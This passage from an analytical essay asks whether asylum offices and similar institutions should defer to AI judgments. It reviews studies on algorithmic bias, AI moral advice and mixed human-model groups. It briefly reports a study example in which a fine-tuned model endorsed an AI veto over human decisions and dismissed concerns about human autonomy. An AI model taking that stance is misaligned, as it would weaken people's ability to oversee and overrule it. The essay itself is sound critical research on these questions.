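Hiring software raised similar doubts before language models were common. Fortune (2019) describes a study of 19 companies that sold it. Vendors claimed their customers were hiring more diverse staff, but the lead investigator, Manish Raghavan, warned that recommending more people doesn't guarantee recommending the right ones. Mullainathan's article met with resistance. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) contrasts the "bias-fixers", who wanted to repair biased systems, with the "bias-blockers", who thought AI had no place in some high-stakes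 decisions.

An audit also finds only the biases that somebody thinks to test for. An auditor who expects honest witnesses to give dates won't think to replace the dates in a file with harvests. Mullainathan recalls that soon after his family moved from India to Los Angeles, they had a portrait taken at Sears, and their faces were barely visible in the prints because the equipment had been set up for white skin. He compares the biased algorithm to that camera, and biased hiring managers to a prejudiced photographer, who would be much harder to fix. But a test with dark-skinned sitters would have quickly exposed the camera's fault, and the photographers apparently hadn't run one.

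Mullainathan's optimism depends on regulation that he said did not yet exist in the United States. Developers would have to store the data they used to build and test an algorithm, and a well-funded agency would need trained auditors to examine those data. Without such access, an algorithm's bias may go unnoticed even if it is easy to find in principle.

### When removing a bias doesn't improve decisions

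In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) defend mental shortcuts and also doubt that a model without cognitive biases would be neutral. They imagine a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one other person. A car with a bias towards inaction keeps going, and a developer who removes that bias makes it turn. Each design reflects a judgement about whether it is worse to cause one death than to allow three, so calling the corrected car "unbiased" hides a moral choice.

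They also point out that how well a mental shortcut works depends on the situation, and that some shortcuts vary between cultures, languages and age groups. So although correcting an AI in every office at once counted in favour of deference, it could also spread one culture's view of good judgment around the world.

Their defence of framing effects is less convincing. They suggest that a doctor might describe a treatment by its survival rate to give a patient hope. That is a reason for the doctor to choose her words carefully. It doesn't show that her own recommendation should depend on whether a textbook happened to print the survival rate or the death rate, because being swayed by accidental wording doesn't make her advice any more useful to the patient.

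The need to choose a standard doesn't favour human officials either. An official who prefers inaction has also chosen one, probably without noticing, and so has a developer who leaves that preference in the model. Anyone correcting a person's or a machine's judgments about values has to separate what people value from their mistakes. But for false alarms in screening, the correct standard isn't in dispute, and removing the error improves the estimate.

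### A mirror of the past

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to deference for another reason. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she argues that AI systems are mirrors that reflect the patterns in their human training data. She describes AI as "literally built to conserve the patterns of the past" (quoted in Smith and Bakiner, 2025). In an interview with New Humanist (2024), she says that people can do what they have never done before, and that relying on AI to plan the future will keep society on its present course. Lee (2025), reviewing the book, considers this contrast between prediction and imagination her most original claim.

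In the interview, Vallor gives the example of a simplified river-crossing puzzle. Models had learned the original problem of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wrong pair together. When researchers asked how to take just a goat across, even the latest models of the time suggested several trips. Vallor concludes that such systems only ever reproduce common patterns, even when their answers are right.

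That conclusion is too strong. Chess models trained on weak players' games beat those players, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged causes in much the same way when random letters replaced the familiar words. Vallor herself says that human history is full of resistance and reinvention, and the training text includes the writings of people who resisted. A mirror of the past would therefore reflect their views as well as the most common ones, although the historical language models suggest that a model won't usually express a reformer's view unprompted.

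People also have only the past to learn from, and reformers have usually argued from principles that their opponents already accepted. One difference is that people keep learning. An official who interviews twenty applicants from a farming region may come to understand how people there date events, and interpret the twenty-first applicant's answers differently. A model with fixed parameters processes the twenty-first file the same way as the first, unless the office adds notes to the prompt or the developer retrains it. Developers could reduce this practical limit.

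Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, replies to the related argument that people can't reason with an AI because nobody can see how it reaches its answers. He suggests that a program may only need to make users feel heard and understood, as the simple chatbot ELIZA did in the 1960s. This reply fails for an asylum office, because an applicant can feel understood by a program that ignores her evidence. Hudson's other point, that language models seem able to justify what they say, is better. A model's justification may not match how it reached its answer, but the same doubt applies to justifications given by officials.

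Vallor also sees a good use for mirrors. Prudentia, the Roman figure of practical wisdom, holds one to examine herself. An asylum office could do something similar by training a model to predict the office's past decisions. If the model gives low scores to stories without dates, the office learns something about its officials without deferring to the model.

### Using human judgment to certify an AI

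Anyone who concludes that an AI is free of human limits has relied on human judgment. If that judgment is too biased to decide asylum claims, it seems odd to trust it to choose what should decide them instead.

This objection can be answered for questions of fact. People can't feel the exact temperature of a room, but they built thermometers that measure it, by checking that different instruments agreed and that ice always melted at the same reading. A flawed judge can build a better one if there are tests that don't depend on the flawed ability. Checking can also be easier than judging. For example, a person can see that a model has contradicted itself without knowing which answer is right.

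People with the same limits have also revised their moral views. Lawmakers who grew up when sex between men was a crime later voted to legalise it, after hearing from people the law harmed and noticing that it conflicted with other principles they held. So a biased starting point does not rule out progress. But these changes came from argument and experience, and the people who changed their minds could explain why. Deference, as defined here, means adopting an answer without settling the question oneself.

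If the official in 1930 could ask an AI with the moral outlook of 2026 about the man who faced prison for a relationship with another man, it would recommend protecting him. By her standards, that answer would suggest that the AI was faulty. If it agreed with her instead, that would not show her whether it was wiser than she was. Its reasons might persuade her, but she would then be relying on her own judgment rather than deferring to the AI.

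Philosophers have long had similar doubts about human moral experts. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* lists several: there may be nothing to know in morality, nobody may be better placed than anyone else to know it, and ordinary people may be unable to recognise experts if they exist. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that proposals to improve people's morality with AI assume that moral expertise is possible and that a machine can have it.

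Asking an AI whether people should defer to it doesn't help. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* notes that a model's checks on its own work can't detect errors it makes consistently. The answer may also depend on training data unrelated to the question. In an example from *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), two models discussed whether an AI should be able to veto decisions on ethical grounds. The one fine-tuned on Dolly, a set of general instructions and answers, endorsed the idea and ignored the concerns about human autonomy. The other, fine-tuned on the programming examples in Magicoder, discussed the tension between the AI's judgment and human oversight. The study scored the first answer 0 percent and the second 100 percent, though one pair of answers proves little.

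### Why approval is weak evidence

Another way to certify an AI is to ask people whether its advice is good. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated GPT-4o's moral advice as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from a representative sample of people. They also rated it above the advice in The Ethicist, the New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas.

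Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, repeated the comparison using GPT-4 and included more demanding readers. They recruited 100 people online, 69 business students, and 18 academics and clergy who work on ethics. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to keep the style similar. Readers who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. When asked to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. The experts picked it 55.5 percent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so chance could easily explain their preference.

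In the main experiment, with 642 people, naming the sources made people less likely to choose the AI's advice. They chose it 46.8 percent of the time when the sources were named and 53.7 percent when they were hidden. A third group, which saw only the dilemmas, wanted an AI's advice 27.4 percent of the time. Seeing the advice may have won people over, but the third group was also asked a different question. They were asked which source they would like to hear from, while the other groups were asked which piece of advice was more useful.

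Good writing may explain part of the approval. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that American adults preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to ones written by undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. Meincke and colleagues also say that their participants judged the advice and its delivery together.

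Even if the style were identical, ratings couldn't reveal a bias that readers share with the model, because readers judge advice by their own standards. Many white readers in 1930 would have approved of talkie's verdict on marriage between people of different races. A model free of its readers' prejudices might get lower ratings as a result. Developers also train chatbots to produce answers that raters like, so high ratings partly show that the training worked.

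The ratings are still some evidence that the AI's advice had no crude mistakes, because experts who compared it with Appiah's without knowing the source would probably have noticed them. But Appiah's replies aren't necessarily correct, and matching a respected columnist's ratings falls far short of showing that an AI is fit to decide people's cases.

### Who supplies the bias instead of the official

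Suppose an asylum office refuses the applicant who dates events by harvests because a model rated her story as vague. The expectation about dates no longer comes from the official, and the table lists the people who might have supplied it.

| Possible source | How the expectation could have reached the refusal | Whether the applicant can find and challenge them |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the training text | Rulings and news reports treated stories with dates as more credible | There are too many to name, and none of them considered her case |
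| Raters | They preferred assessments that marked down stories without dates | The developer may know who they are, but she doesn't |
| The developer | It wrote a rule about credibility, or left the matter to the model | She can name the company and read any published rules, but it may have no duty to answer her |
| Whoever chose the outcome for training | They rewarded the model for matching decisions by officials who expected dates | Her lawyer could attack the choice if records of it exist and a court can see them |
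| Whoever wrote the prompt | They told the model to treat missing dates as a warning sign | They probably work for the office, so a court could question them if it saw the prompt |

The official was easier to identify, and on appeal a lawyer could ask why the missing dates mattered to her. But her answer might not have been the real reason. Mullainathan argues that people construct explanations for their behaviour afterwards, and that these explanations shift. A single refusal also reveals little about an official's habits. It took years of court records to show how much the judges in San Francisco differed.

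Anyone with access to the model could add dates to the applicant's file, run it again many times and see whether the rating rises. Moving a bias from an official to a model can therefore make the bias easier to prove but the responsible person harder to find. Which matters more to the applicant depends on whether the law lets her lawyer run that test. If it doesn't, she can no longer question an official and has no new way to prove the bias.

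Even researchers may be unable to tell what caused a change in a model's judgments. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that advice on two famous dilemmas shifted between versions towards saving more people. It raises two possible explanations, that better logic made the model more open to moral arithmetic or that the developers had introduced their own ethical views. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *The AI Mirror*, Vallor traces the values in AI to a small minority of Silicon Valley leaders and developers. The training experiments suggest that this is only a partial explanation, since reward models trained on the same ratings differed depending on which pretrained model they were built on.

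This uncertainty can be convenient for an institution. Hudson quotes Vallor's warning that opaque AI systems offer those in power "a virtually bulletproof accountability shield". The office can blame the model, the developer can blame the office's prompt, and both may be partly right. But the office can correct the bias without settling who caused it. It could instruct the model to accept other ways of dating events and then test whether the instruction works. A law could also make the office answerable for every decision it sends out, whatever the source of the bias.

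### Mixed groups of people and models

An institution can also combine people's judgments with those of models. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested this with news headlines about age, sex and ethnicity. Half were real, and in the other half the researchers had swapped the groups, so a headline saying men felt better off financially than women now said the reverse. Eighteen models estimated how likely each headline was to be true, and the researchers compared these estimates with people's answers from an earlier experiment.

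The average person was right 55.0 percent of the time and the models between 55.4 and 72.1 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the models were often more biased. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated real headlines with good news about white people 0.17 more likely than those about Black people. The gap was 0.24 for GPT-4o, the most accurate model, and 0.32 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the next best. Some of this gap may reflect knowledge of real inequality, which makes good news about the richer group more plausible. Still, GPT-4o was more accurate than the average person on this task but also more biased, so whether to defer to it depends on which of the two matters more.

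To measure how far two judges make the same mistakes, Abels and Lenaerts used the statistic

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁)

where N₁₁ is the number of headlines both judge correctly, N₀₀ the number both get wrong, and N₁₀ and N₀₁ the numbers that only one of them gets right. Suppose two judges are each right on 60 headlines out of 100. If their errors are independent, these numbers should be about 36, 16, 24 and 24, and Q is 0. If they are both right on 50 and both wrong on 30, Q is 0.875. The average was 0.387 between people, 0.855 between models and 0.548 in mixed groups.

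The researchers then combined the answers of groups of eight in different ways, including a simple average and a method that learned how much weight to give each member on each subject. With the second method, a member could count for more on headlines about age than on those about ethnicity. The table shows accuracy and the bias on real headlines about ethnicity.

| Group of eight | Accuracy, simple average | Bias | Accuracy, weights by subject | Bias |
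|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 0.17 | 74.9% | 0.08 |
| Random models | 65.2% | 0.24 | 70.1% | 0.14 |
| Strongest models | 65.4% | 0.24 | 75.2% | 0.11 |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 0.21 | 77.7% | 0.05 |
| People and strongest models | 67.8% | 0.23 | 81.3% | 0.04 |

Averaging the judgments of people and models without weights left more bias than averaging those of people alone. When the judgments were weighted, the mixed groups were the most accurate and the least biased. The weighted group of people was almost as accurate as the weighted group of the strongest models, and less biased. An institution that already knew whose judgment to trust on which subject would have gained very little accuracy by replacing its staff with models.

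The study used a single set of headlines, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested. The researchers also set the weights using headlines they already knew to be true or false, though they tested the weights on other headlines. An asylum office rarely knows for certain which claims are true. It could have officials and models separately judge a random sample of claims, then investigate those claims in full to learn who is reliable about which country. But no investigation would show whose judgment to trust on how much doubt to resolve in an applicant's favour, so the office would have to choose those weights itself and defend the choice.
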